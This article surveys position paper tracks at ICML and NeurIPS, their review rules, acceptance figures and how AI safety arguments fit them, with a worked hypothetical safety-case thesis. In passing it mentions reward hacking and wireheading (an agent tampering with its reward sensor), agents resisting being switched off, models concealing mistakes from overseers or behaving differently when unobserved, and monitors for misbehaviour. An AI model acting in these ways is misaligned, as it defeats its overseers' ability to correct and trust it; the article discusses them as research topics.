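# Position paper tracks at machine learning conferences and their use for AI safety arguments

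## Position papers, conference review and what came before 2024

A position paper argues for a view about what a research field should do, and reviewers judge it on its argument more than on new results. The largest machine learning conferences had no regular track for such papers until 2024, when the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) opened one with its own chairs, review criteria and call for papers. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) followed in 2025. In *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, track chairs Engelhardt and Gorman (2025) credited ICML's example. The tracks matter to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, because some of that field's central writing argues about risks and priorities without reporting experiments.

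### How a conference paper gets published

In machine learning the conference paper is usually the final publication, whereas in many other sciences researchers present work at a conference and publish it later in a journal. ICML's 2024 call for papers allowed eight pages of text plus unlimited references and appendices in the main track, the ordinary route for original research. Accepted papers went into the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, a permanent and citable series. ICML barred authors from submitting work that they had already published or had under review elsewhere, but they could submit work they had presented at a workshop without archival publication.

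A paper can therefore be published in only one place, and the choice affects careers. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) suggest that an author who proposes a fix to an existing practice gains a separate, citable publication, while one who proposes an untried direction may seem speculative to hiring, grant and tenure committees. They offer this as an explanation but did not measure it.

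The basic path from submission to decision has changed little since 2012. *Business Meeting* (Langford, Pineau and colleagues, 2012), a detailed account by that year's programme chairs, who run the whole process, reports 890 submissions, 470 reviewers and 50 area chairs. An area chair oversees the reviews of a batch of papers and recommends decisions. Review was double-blind, meaning that reviewers did not know who wrote a paper and authors did not know who reviewed it (ICML, *Detailed instructions for Program Committee members*).

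Each paper had three reviewers. Software helped match the first, and two area chairs each picked another by hand. Authors then had four days to answer the reviews in a rebuttal of at most 4,000 characters, and they could upload a revised version. After a discussion period, the primary area chair wrote a meta-review that weighed the reviews and recommended a decision. If the reviewers had split, the secondary area chair independently wrote another, and if the two area chairs disagreed, they took the paper to the programme chairs. ICML accepted 242 papers, or 27.2%. Langford and Pineau said these layers were meant to make decisions fair and robust and to give controversial papers a chance.

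Reviewers had a median load of six papers, and those who answered a survey spent an average of 27 hours reviewing. That is a few hours per paper, enough to follow an argument and inspect a table but rarely enough to rerun an experiment.

By 2024 ICML had added a layer of senior area chairs, and Kolter, Heller and colleagues (*ICML 2024*) set aside one week for rebuttals and one for discussion. Reviewing now ran through OpenReview, a website where these conferences collect submissions and publish some of the reviews. The chairs could desk-reject papers that broke the submission rules, which means turning them away before any reviewer sees them.

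### Results, positions and kinds of safety argument

Main-track papers at ICML 2024 had to contain novel theoretical or empirical results. The typical claim is that method A beats method B, and safety research produces many claims of this kind. ICML's *Conference schedule* for 2012 lists a talk by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel, "Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes", in a session on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Exploration means trying actions with uncertain outcomes, and a real robot can destroy itself by doing so. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) explain in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that one remedy is to keep the agent among states from which it can return. One research claim, which an experiment can test, is that agents under this restriction suffer fewer disasters than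 agents that explore at random.

A position has the form "the field should do C". Yang and colleagues give the safety example that machine learning safety should be a mainstream research agenda. No single experiment could settle that, because the answer depends on how AI will develop, how bad the possible harms are and what researchers would otherwise be doing. Yang and colleagues point out that a reviewer can test a complaint about a flawed benchmark, but has to judge the long-run course of research to assess a claim about priorities. ICML's 2026 call sends papers of the type "everyone should use my new and better learning algorithm" back to the main track despite the word "should", because they depend entirely on whether the algorithm is better.

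Safety writing that leans on argument comes in several kinds, and *Concrete Problems* happens to contain examples of each.

A conceptual safety argument concerns how AI could cause harm or be made safe, and rests mainly on reasoning. One example is the argument Amodei and colleagues make about "wireheading", which a reader can assess by going through its steps. Any reward, even the score in a board game, has to be computed in some physical device, such as a sensor or a set of transistors. An agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with that device and give itself a high score. Therefore, no designer can build a perfectly faithful implementation of an abstract goal.

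A strategic safety argument concerns which research, institutions or policies would reduce risk from AI. The same paper makes one when it advises researchers to frame accidents in terms of practical problems with current methods, because talk of superintelligent agents can become speculative and imprecise. Someone could accept the wireheading argument and still reject this advice about where to put effort.

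Theoretical alignment work consists of definitions, theorems, models and research agendas about making AI systems pursue intended goals. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Amodei and colleagues discuss, is a formal model in which an agent and a human work together towards the human's goals. Researchers have applied it to an agent that might stop a human from switching it off. A theorem about such a model is a novel result, so it can be submitted to the main track, which has also been open to some conceptual alignment papers. A definition or agenda without a theorem is harder to fit to the criterion of novel results.

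### Machine Learning that Matters

Before 2024, an author with an argument but no results could still submit a paper through ordinary conference review. Kiri Wagstaff, a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had such a paper accepted in 2012. *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) argued that much of machine learning had lost touch with problems important to science and society. Wagstaff called it a position paper and told readers to expect no algorithms, theorems, experiments or results.

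She complained that researchers tested new algorithms on the same standard data sets, many of them from a public archive at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), and seldom asked whether a gain mattered to botanists or doctors. She also argued that averaging accuracy across domains is not very informative, because 80% may be good enough for sorting irises, but a person about to eat a wild mushroom wants 99% or better. Researchers earned little credit for framing a problem, collecting the data or persuading people to use the result, because reviewers tended to read "machine learning contribution" as a new algorithm or a new theoretical analysis.

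Wagstaff wanted researchers to measure dollars or lives saved, and she wanted journals or conferences to ask outside experts for short comments. She also set six "Impact Challenges", including a legal decision that relies on a machine learning analysis, $100 million saved through better decisions, and a 50% cut in cybersecurity break-ins.

In a 2012 paper, Wagstaff surveyed 152 papers from the previous year's ICML and found experiments in 148. Of those, 34 (23%) used only UCI or synthetic data, and just one interpreted its results in the context of the domain that the data came from. Reviewers could check this part of the paper thoroughly, since anyone with the proceedings could repeat the count. The paper gives 148 out of 152 as 93% when it is 97%, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

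Wagstaff's critics questioned how she got from the count to her conclusion. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher who heard the talk, replied in *Machine Learning as Engine Design* (2012). He accepted the 23% figure and found it unsurprising at a conference mainly about methods. He compared this work to engine design, where testing power output on a rig is informative even though it cannot show how a family car will drive. In his view, Wagstaff was scolding an engine laboratory for not producing finished cars. Open Thoughts' *Machine Learning already matters* (2012) disputed her premise with counterexamples, including email filtering, the research project behind Apple's Siri, and software that recommends HIV therapies, which the blogger thought already met Wagstaff's challenge of saving a human life.

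Lawrence's objection is more damaging. The contents of ICML papers that Wagstaff counted could reflect either a methods conference working as intended or a field that has gone wrong, so she needed other reasons to conclude the second. Her reasons concerned incentives and what reviewers ask for, but they came from experience, and her survey did not test them.

ICML gave the paper a plenary session and included it in the proceedings. A paper of pure argument could therefore get into the main track, but we can't tell from one success among 242 accepted papers how many similar submissions were rejected or how many authors never tried.

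### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

The other common route was the preprint, a paper that authors post online without waiting for peer review. *Concrete Problems* circulated this way from June 2016. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They defined an accident as harmful and unexpected results from a system built for an objective its designer had in mind, and they sorted accidents by where the process went wrong. They illustrated each of the five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

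| Where things go wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The designer wrote down the wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that way is faster |
| The designer wrote down the wrong objective | Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| The right objective is too expensive to evaluate often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone, for lack of frequent human checks |
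| The learning process itself causes harm | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| The training data do not match the place of use | Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaners in an office |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that the failures it listed have general causes beyond a designer's carelessness, which makes them a subject for machine learning research. It also argued that the problems would grow as agents became more autonomous and their surroundings more complex. The paper proposed experiments to study them. In one on side effects, a simulated agent would move a block through a room of vases, with a new layout every episode and no explicit instruction to avoid breaking the vases. In one on oversight, an agent would see its reward on a random 10% of episodes, and researchers would measure whether it learned nearly as fast as one that saw every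 reward.

A reviewer in 2016 could have checked a good deal here even without results, including some small-scale theory. To discourage side effects, a designer might penalise the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state *s*ᵢ and the initial state *s*₀. But an agent that minimises this penalty will also resist changes it did not cause, including those made by other people. A better baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, although doing nothing is dangerous for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.

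Another option is to penalise "empowerment", which measures in bits how much an agent's possible actions can determine its future state. An agent whose only choice is whether to press a button that cuts power to a million homes has at most one bit of empowerment, so the measure misses the size of the impact. A reader can check all of these objections by hand. The reviewer could also look up the reported cases, such as an evolved circuit that was meant to keep time but became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer, and judge whether the experiments were feasible.

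At the time, no one could check the forecast that reward hacking would become more common, or the choice of these five problems over others. Omissions in a taxonomy tend to show up only when it is compared with real systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later made that comparison, matching three of the definitions to real-world cases and looking for what the framework had left out.

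The preprint was still influential. Yang and colleagues include it in a short list of machine learning papers that shifted research agendas, describe it as the closest of them to a pure position paper, and credit its proposed experiments with structuring much of the later alignment literature. They chose the list by hand and with hindsight, so it doesn't show how such preprints usually fare. The preprint's six authors were also at leading laboratories and universities, so they could count on being read, which an unknown doctoral student could not. A preprint alone also doesn't provide a review decision or an entry in archival proceedings.

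### Why ICML opened a separate track

Kolter and the other three programme chairs of ICML 2024 wrote in a blog post that they introduced the position paper track mainly because, as machine learning had grown, many of its most important discussions were happening outside traditional technical papers. They gave no figures, but the history of *Concrete Problems* fits their description. They wanted to encourage those discussions and a respectful exchange of views.

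ICML's organisers wrote in their call for position papers that many important contributions discussed a trend or advocated a viewpoint, and so did not fit the usual form of a conference research paper. They wanted such work published and debated within the conference itself. The main track required novel results, but the organisers told position paper reviewers to look for a compelling perspective that deserved more exposure, whether or not they agreed with it. Suggested topics included research priorities and the concerns of "the AI ethics community or the AI/AGI safety community".

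The organisers tried to give position papers the same standing as other submissions. They had the same deadline, page limit and double-blind review and went into the same proceedings, and ICML expected similar acceptance rates in both tracks. Authors could now hope for the same publication credit for a position paper as for any other conference paper.

Kiri Wagstaff, the chair of the new position paper track, signed the announcement sent to a machine learning mailing list on 20 December 2023. One paper in the first year's proceedings, *Position: Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (Rolnick and colleagues, 2024), took up a subject Wagstaff had written about before. It argued that the field systematically undervalues research driven by applications, partly because of how it reviews papers, hires and teaches.

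## The ICML position track from 2024 to 2026

ICML has run its position track three times and has revised the call for papers each year. In 2024 it gave reviewers six criteria: a paper had to state a clear position, support it with reasoning and evidence, show that the topic was important, raise something the community could usefully discuss, be clearly written, and cover the relevant literature and events. The 2025 and 2026 calls both kept the instruction that reviewers need not agree with the position, and both added rules about how authors must argue.

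### How the calls changed

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review criteria | Six | Seven (alternative views added) | Eight (call to action added) |
| Title | Starts with "Position Paper:" | Starts with "Position:" and states the position | As in 2025 |
| Statement of the position in the abstract, and in bold in the introduction | No rule | Compulsory | Recommended |
| "Alternative Views" section | No rule | Compulsory | Compulsory |
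| "Call to Action" section | No rule | No rule | Recommended |
| Falsifiable position | No rule | No rule | Compulsory |
| AI safety community among the suggested topics | Yes | No | No |

ICML narrowed the track's definition in 2025. In 2024 the organisers had mentioned papers that discuss a trend, but in 2025 they wanted arguments about "what should be done". The title also had to state the position. ICML gave "Position: Stop Research on Psychic Properties of Machine Learning" as a joke example of a title that does this, and "Position: Psychic Quantum Atelic Learning" as one that doesn't. The organisers seem to have applied the rule loosely, since in 2026 ICML accepted "Position: Spatial Fairness: Foundations, Pitfalls, and a Path Forward", whose title names a subject but doesn't take a position on it.

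The compulsory "Alternative Views" section also dates from 2025. In it, authors must describe and answer at least one viable position opposed to their own, not a straw man. On 28 January 2025, two days before the deadline for full papers, the organisers clarified that the section had to be in the main body, so authors could not move it to an appendix to save space under the eight-page limit. The section helps reviewers who have no experiments to check, because they can assess whether the author found the strongest objection and answered it well.

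ICML raised the standard again in 2026. To count as a scientific contribution, a position now had to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives". The organisers discouraged technical papers with only a minor persuasive element and nontechnical papers that "promote unsupported opinion". Under the new call-to-action criterion, a paper should make clear which steps to take and who should take them. The call to action doesn't need its own section, but reviewers assess it either way.

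They also changed one word in the significance criterion. Authors had to show that their *topic* was important in 2024 and 2025, and that their *position* was important in 2026. A paper that made a trivial proposal about a grave risk could meet the older criterion but not the newer one.

In 2025 ICML dropped the AI safety community and "Research priorities for ML" from its suggested topics, and it restored neither in 2026. The 2025 list had two entries on ethics and one on regulation, which covered licensing, evaluation, disclosure and monitoring after deployment. ICML gave no reason for the changes. It described the list as open-ended in all three years, so safety papers were still eligible. In 2026, for example, ICML accepted a paper by Tushita Jha, Rory Švarc and Mateusz Bagiński that distinguishes three concepts of "AI alignment" and argues that an intervention can promote one while setting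 back another.

The International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN) opened a position track in 2025 that was close to ICML's first version. Its *Call for Position Papers* listed six criteria with nearly the same names as ICML's six from 2024, in the same order, and used the same "Position Paper:" prefix. IJCNN did not require authors to address opposing views, which ICML had just made compulsory. It also planned to move submissions that looked like research papers to a research track, whereas ICML told authors to submit such work there themselves. NeurIPS instead organised its 2026 criteria around novelty, rigour and significance.

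### Submissions, acceptances and reviewers

ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024) lists 75 position papers and more than 2,600 main-track papers. The following year's fact sheet (ICML, 2025) lists 73 position papers and 3,260 main-track papers. Position papers therefore made up just under 3% of accepted papers in 2024 and just over 2% in 2025. The acceptance rates in the fact sheets, 27.5% and 27%, are for the main track only. Neither fact sheet gives the number of position papers submitted, so the position track's acceptance rate cannot be calculated from them.

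The audit by Yang and colleagues includes the same number of accepted papers for 2025, 73, and 23 rejected ones. The 23 are only the rejected papers that remained visible on OpenReview, which excludes desk-rejected papers and rejected papers that their authors withdrew. The share of accepted papers in the audit, 76% (73 of 96), is therefore higher than the track's acceptance rate.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports 743 submissions to the 2026 position track, 3% of ICML's total of 24,661, but there is no matching count of acceptances. ICML accepted 6,552 papers, or 26.6%, across both tracks. ICML (2026) put both totals under "main conference track", although the submission total includes the 743 position papers. At the overall acceptance rate, the position track would have accepted about 198 papers, well over twice as many as in 2025, but the actual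 number could be quite different. Estimating it by subtracting main-track acceptances from the total would require a very precise acceptance rate for the main track, since an error of one percentage point amounts to 239 papers, about a third of all position submissions.

In 2024 ICML assigned position papers to reviewers who had volunteered by ticking a box in OpenReview. From 2025 it exempted position paper authors from reciprocal reviewing, which requires qualified authors to review for the conference. By 2026 the track had its own reviewers and area chairs. Kim and colleagues count 17,886 reviewers in total and 17,310 in the main track, which leaves 576 for position papers. The position track had about 1.3 submissions per reviewer, close to the main track's 1.4.

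ICML banned all reviewers from using large language models (LLMs) in 2025. In 2026 it allowed many main-track reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but kept the ban for all position reviewers. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some main-track papers and reviewers to the strict or the permissive policy and found almost no effect on scores or decisions. The experiment excluded the position track, so it could not show whether the ban had any effect there. Some reviewers probably ignored the ban, since in an anonymous survey 22.5% of those under the strict policy reported using an LLM.

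The position track also had fewer people making the final decisions. In the main track, senior area chairs discussed borderline papers and supported the four programme chairs. In the position track, two track chairs supervised the area chairs and made the decisions themselves. Whether a paper was accepted could therefore depend a good deal on how those two people understood words such as "credible" and "falsifiable".

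### Award-winning position papers

ICML gave two awards for outstanding position papers in 2025 (AIhub, *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!*, 2025). Sanchaita Hazra, Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder and Tuhin Chakrabarty won one for arguing that AI safety should prioritise the future of work. They wrote that safety efforts concentrate on harmful content, manipulation and existential risks, and neglect AI's effects on livelihoods and inequality. They recommended support for workers in transition and collective licensing to pay people whose work trains AI systems. Jaeho Kim, Yunseok Lee and Seulki Lee won the other for proposing a peer review system in which authors rate the reviews they receive and good reviewers earn formal credit.

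Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann won in 2026 with "Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit". In the abstract on ICML's *Outstanding Position Paper Award* page, they argue that methods designed to stop models from producing harmful output can also be used for censorship and manipulation, and they match current techniques to possible and actual misuse. Li Qiwei and colleagues received an honourable mention for a paper arguing that technical research on deepfakes neglects the victims of AI-generated intimate imagery.

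Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, describe how the two track chairs, Dale Schuurmans and Jerry Zhu, selected papers for awards. Area chairs nominated papers, and each track chair read all of the nominations independently. Their rankings were nearly identical. This is mildly reassuring about whether people can judge arguments consistently, although two chairs ranking nominated papers is a much easier test than several reviewers scoring ordinary submissions. The chairs praised the top two papers for raising neglected issues, giving clear evidence, considering alternatives and proposing practical steps. These reasons closely match the 2026 criteria.

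In both years, a winning paper argued about the direction of safety or alignment research, even though ICML no longer listed AI safety as a topic. Both papers criticised what safety researchers were already doing. There were too few awards to tell whether the chairs preferred such criticism to other safety arguments.

### A safety thesis under the eight criteria

A hypothetical submission, "Position: Developers Should Publish a Safety Case Before Deploying a Model Internally", illustrates the 2026 criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Internal deployment means that a company uses a model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, often before the public has access.

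The paper easily meets the position criterion because its title states who should do what and when. Similar papers exist, such as "Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents", which ELLIS Institute Tübingen lists as an ICML 2026 paper. The author would need to specify which models the rule covers, because a company may train hundreds of small models that could do little damage.

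Support takes more work, because the thesis depends on at least four claims:

1. A model can cause serious harm while only its developer is using it.
2. Checks that developers carry out before a public release come too late to prevent this harm.
3. Writing a safety case leads developers to find or fix dangers they would otherwise miss.
4. Publishing the safety case achieves something that a confidential one would not.

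Records of models exceeding their permissions during internal use would support the first claim. For the second, the author could compare developers' written safety policies and note which checks apply before internal use. For the third, the author could draw on industries such as nuclear power, which used safety cases long before AI developers did, but would have to explain why the comparison holds for systems whose behaviour is much harder to predict. The fourth claim is easy to forget, but it needs separate support, because evidence for safety cases in general does not show that anyone should publish them.

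To establish significance, the author needs to show that this particular rule would make a difference, not just that advanced AI may be dangerous. For instance, the author could document how many months models spend in internal use before release, and whether they have access to a company's source code, security systems or training runs during that time.

Discussion potential should be easy to establish. Many people at ICML work for companies that would have to follow the rule, and they could reasonably disagree about its cost. A reviewer who thinks the rule would be a mistake can still give the paper a high score on this criterion.

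The strongest alternative view is probably that a developer should give its safety case confidentially to a regulator or an outside auditor, who could check it without showing attackers where the defences are weak. The author might reply that a regulator may lack the staff to find errors that hundreds of outside researchers would spot, and could propose publishing a version without the sensitive details. Another critic might say that safety cases create false confidence, since the company that wants to use the model also writes the argument for its safety. Both views are credible, whereas "safety does not matter" would be a straw man.

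The call to action has to assign specific tasks rather than make a general appeal such as "The community should take internal deployment seriously." Developers could agree on a capability level above which the rule applies, auditors could draft a template, and a few companies could try it on their next model and report how long it took.

Communicating well mostly means defining terms early. For example, "internally" might or might not include contractors and business partners with early access, and readers need to know which to judge how burdensome the rule would be. For context, the author should cite earlier work on safety cases, existing company policies, relevant laws and known incidents, including any that turned out to be harmless.

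The paper also has to meet ICML's general standard. The position "Developers should avoid catastrophic accidents" would fail because it is obvious. The safety-case thesis is not obvious, since informed people who care a great deal about accidents could still reject it.

The thesis "everyone should use our new monitor", where a monitor is software that watches a model's actions for signs of misbehaviour, is a clear call to action. But nearly all of its support would be results showing that the monitor catches more bad behaviour, with fewer false alarms, than its competitors. The alternative views would be other monitors. Because the recommendation would depend almost entirely on those results, reviewers would need to examine the test data and the comparisons, which is what main-track reviewers do. Engelhardt and Gorman gave a similar reason for desk-rejecting papers of this kind at NeurIPS,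 saying that the papers were narrow in scope and raised questions better suited to technical reviewers.

The author could turn the monitor paper into a position paper by arguing that developers should run *some* independent monitor on every model they deploy internally. That thesis would still hold if someone found a better product, and it raises wider questions about cost, privacy and who should control the monitor.

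ICML has not always applied this distinction so strictly. In a position paper accepted in 2026, Lele Cao proposed a new set of measurements for how hard it is to predict what happens next in a game environment, and called for them to become standard in research on game worlds and reinforcement learning. That comes close to "everyone should use my new method", but it has a better claim to be a position. A reporting standard is useful only if many researchers adopt it, so whether they should adopt it is a separate question from how well the measurements work.

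### Facts and values in a "should" claim

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. For example, a black swan would refute "all swans are white". It is harder to see what could refute "developers should publish safety cases", since no observation can directly contradict a statement about what people ought to do. ICML's call did not define "falsifiable". If the organisers had meant that recommendations themselves must be directly refutable, they would have excluded the arguments about "what should be done" that they were asking for.

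A more workable reading is to separate the factual premises from the value premises. Take a simplified version of the safety-case argument. Let *p*₀ be the chance that an internal deployment causes serious harm without a published safety case, *p*₁ the chance with one, *H* the badness of the harm, and *C* the cost of the rule, including delay and leaked information. If the only aim is to get the greatest expected benefit, developers should publish when

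(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *C*.

The two probabilities are factual, and so is much of the downside, such as the number of weeks of delay. Deciding how bad the harm is and how many weeks of delay are worth accepting to avoid it requires value judgments.

Suppose the author believes that a rule requiring safety cases would cut the risk from 1% to 0.8% per deployment, counts the harm as equal to a $1 billion loss, and puts the cost at $1 million. The expected benefit is 0.2% of $1 billion, or $2 million, so the rule is worthwhile. If a study then shows that the risk falls only to 0.95%, the benefit drops to $500,000 and the author should give up the position. But someone who counts the same harm as equal to a $5 billion loss still expects a benefit of $2.5 million and can keep recommending the rule. Whether the study refutes the position depends on how the author values the harm, so an author who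 wants a falsifiable position has to state those values as well as the facts, or at least state how large a reduction in risk would justify the cost.

This does not yet make the thesis testable in practice. To distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.95% risk at a 5% significance level with 80% power, researchers would have to compare around 600,000 deployments with published safety cases against as many without, and no one will run that study. The author could instead choose a premise that is easier to test and write: "I would abandon this position if outside experts examined the first twenty published safety cases and found no danger that the developers' ordinary tests had missed." This tests only one way in which safety cases might help. They might also make developers more careful because outsiders are watching. But if the author switched to that explanation after a bad result, readers could see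 that the argument had changed, because the author had announced the test in advance. Such statements were very rare before ICML introduced its 2026 standard. Yang and colleagues found only one in 191 position papers from 2025.

Accepted papers vary in how much of their argument is factual. In "Position: Age Estimation Models Do Not Process Biometric Data" (ICML 2026), Nikita Marshalkin tested 14 models on three face verification benchmarks and found that models built to estimate age fell far short of the accuracy needed to identify individuals. An age estimator that reliably identified people would refute this finding. Marshalkin also asks regulators to distinguish between briefly processing a face and storing a template of it. That recommendation depends partly on a value judgment about what privacy law should protect.

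In another 2026 paper, Ted Fujimoto and Benz argued that AI researchers must lead research on arms control for military AI. One of their premises is that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks in the past, a claim historians could dispute with evidence. Whether researchers have a duty to lead depends partly on values.

Reviewers can still examine value premises by asking whether the author has stated them, whether people with different values would have reason to accept the conclusion, and whether the author would accept the premises' other implications. For example, an author who wrote that any reduction in the risk of catastrophe justifies any delay would also have to support banning internal deployment altogether, since that would reduce the risk further. If the author doesn't support a ban, the premise is too strong and the argument needs a different one.

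The standard is hardest to meet for safety arguments about systems that do not exist yet. When an author recommends a precaution against an irreversible harm, the observation that would settle the matter would come too late to be useful. The author can still derive a prediction that can be tested sooner, such as that models will become better at concealing mistakes from their overseers within two years, and state how much its failure would lower confidence in the position. Such a failure would not refute the position, because the danger might only be taking longer to appear.

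## The first NeurIPS position track in 2025

NeurIPS opened its position track in spring 2025 as a pilot. In *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, Engelhardt and Rudin (2025) hoped the track would get researchers to discuss how their methods affect science and society. They promised that accepted papers would appear in the proceedings and could be presented as talks or posters.

The NeurIPS (2025) call for papers used the same seven criteria as ICML's that year and the same joke about psychic learning methods. The "Alternative Views" section was optional at NeurIPS, but ICML required it. NeurIPS also asked for papers with a wider scope than any single area of machine learning, and listed arguments for or against a research direction as suitable, "not a particular algorithm or solution". The track chairs relied heavily on that last phrase when screening submissions.

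### From 657 submissions to 40 papers

Engelhardt and Gorman received 657 submissions by the 22 May deadline and desk-rejected 140 (21%). They rejected papers at this stage if they had trouble understanding the argument, the formatting was wrong, or the title did not express the argument. The chairs and their assistants screened every paper by hand, without AI tools, and read each desk-rejected paper a second time.

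Rejected authors received only a few words of explanation. The chairs apologised for this and wrote to authors individually. They upheld most of the rejections but sent a few papers on to review after what they called "pretty intense" internal debate. The chairs also considered setting up a public appeals process because the criteria were more subjective than authors were used to.

The 140 desk rejections left 517 papers. After withdrawals and reinstatements, the chairs fully considered 496 and accepted 40, according to the retrospective NeurIPS (2025) published with the decisions. That is about 8% of the papers they considered and 6% of those submitted. The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.5%, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). At that rate, the position track would have accepted about 122 of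 its 496 papers.

The position chairs said they accepted only 40 papers so that they could give each author more attention. They planned new presentation formats and individual advice on communication to help the papers start a public discussion. NeurIPS's *Oral 4C Position Paper Panels* (2025) lists two half-hour panels with three papers each. One covered consent and machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model), and the other covered research integrity. The other 34 papers may have benefited from the communication advice, but panels for six papers are a weak reason for accepting so few.

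A shortage of space does not convincingly explain the position track's lower acceptance rate either. The main-track chairs said they had ended up comfortably below the venue's capacity. Matching the main track's acceptance rate would have taken another 82 position papers, equal to about 1.5% of the 5,290 papers in the main track.

After authors complained that the track was too exclusive and its range of viewpoints too narrow, the chairs stood by their decision for 2025 but recommended that future tracks aim for a higher acceptance rate. They also replied that the 40 accepted papers touched on many of the topics that authors had raised. This answers only part of the complaint, because two papers on the same topic can recommend opposite policies, so covering a topic does not ensure a range of viewpoints on it.

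### Papers that recommend their own method

Engelhardt and Gorman described many submissions as "semi-technical". These papers typically argued that researchers should apply a certain method, new or already published, to a wide range of problems, and offered benchmark results as evidence. The chairs desk-rejected them and suggested the main track or a specialised workshop instead. They did not report how many of the 140 were semi-technical.

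The main track is the obvious place for a new method, but a paper recommending an already published method is harder to place. If the inventor of the safety monitor in the earlier example had published it with its test results a year ago, those results would no longer be new enough for the main track, and the recommendation would still depend too heavily on them for the position track. A workshop might accept the paper, but often without archival publication.

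Authors who had picked the wrong track could not switch that year. The main track's deadline was 15 May, a week before the position track's (NeurIPS, 2025), so the main track had closed before the position chairs started reading papers.

The chairs' rule is hard to apply when a general approach has only one implementation. An author might argue that developers should test whether models behave differently when they seem to be unobserved, and might have written the only such test. The chairs would then have to decide whether the paper recommends the approach or the product, and their decision could depend on a detail as small as whether the title names the test.

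Many people thought the track was biased against technical topics. The following year's chairs, writing for NeurIPS (2026), attributed this partly to the desk rejections and partly to a reviewer pool that may have been skewed towards certain kinds of expertise. But some of it was deliberate, since the 2025 chairs said in their retrospective that they had turned down some excellent papers with high technical merit because they focused on methods or required specialised knowledge that might limit broader engagement.

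### Review without a rebuttal

The chairs dropped the rebuttal as an experiment. In NeurIPS's *What’s Next on the Position Paper Track* (2025), they reasoned that authors usually need rebuttals to clear up misunderstandings about experiments, and reviewers of position papers do not evaluate experiments. They wanted authors and critics to debate the substance in public, on OpenReview or elsewhere. Authors could comment on the quality of their reviews in a private survey and report suspected reviewer misconduct for the chairs to adjudicate.

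In the retrospective, the chairs added that research had shown that rebuttals are prone to bias and expose reviewers to "peer review bullying". They said that area chairs had read the survey answers, including authors' plans for revision, before recommending decisions. Adjudication was only for reviewers' conduct, and the chairs never intended it to change scores.

Most of the track's reviews are not public, which limits the plan for public debate. Yang and colleagues could find accessible reviews for only 95 papers, 40 accepted and 55 rejected, because NeurIPS does not publish submissions that authors withdraw after rejection. Nearly nine in ten of the rejected papers therefore have no public reviews to answer. Public debate after the decision may be useful to the field, but it comes too late to help the author.

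The claim about experiments is also weak, since a reviewer can misread a premise as easily as a table of results. Consider this short argument:

1. If developers cannot tell whether a model is deceiving them, they should not rely on what it reports about its own goals.
2. Developers cannot currently tell.
3. Therefore, they should not rely on those reports.

The argument requires only that developers have no reliable way to check whether current models are deceiving them. A reviewer might misread the second premise as the stronger claim that the models are deceiving them, look for evidence of deception, find none and recommend rejection.

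Reviewers can also misread inferences. If an author argues that outside audits are necessary for safe deployment, a reviewer might object that one company passed an audit but still had an accident. That shows only that audits are not sufficient. A counterexample to the author's claim would be a safe deployment without an audit.

An author could correct either mistake in two sentences, but in 2025 could not send them to the reviewer before the decision. Authors could reach the area chair through the survey, but the chairs had asked them to discuss substance in other forums, so those who followed the instructions may have left out corrections that could have helped them. The chairs later acknowledged that some authors had taken the new process at face value, while others had struggled because they followed advice from earlier conferences.

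### How much rebuttals change

The evidence on rebuttals comes from other conferences, where most papers report experiments, and some of it supports the chairs. In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) studied more than 4,000 reviews from the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They found that authors' responses had a marginal influence on final scores, mainly for borderline papers. A reviewer's final score depended much more on the initial score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores.

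Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, analysed more than 19,000 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024 and 2025. After the rebuttal, 81% of scores were unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025. But small changes can matter when papers compete for few places. About 10% of the papers ranked in the top half before the rebuttal had dropped out of that group afterwards, compared with nearly 20% of those in the top 30% and more than 40% of those in the top 5%.

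NeurIPS accepted about 8% of its position papers and removed the rebuttal from the track. If ICLR is any guide, rebuttals would have considerably changed the order of the top papers. The new order would not necessarily have been better, because Kargaran and colleagues could not separate the effect of authors' replies from reviewers' tendency to move towards each other's scores. The position chairs also did not select papers by score alone.

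A randomised trial gives some reason to think that reviewers respond to a good correction. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) asked 108 researchers to review a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph. One group saw only a frozen frame, which made the method look almost useless, and scored the paper lower than the group that saw the working animation. The experimenters then blamed a technical error and showed the first group the full animation. Its revised scores did not differ significantly from the other group's.

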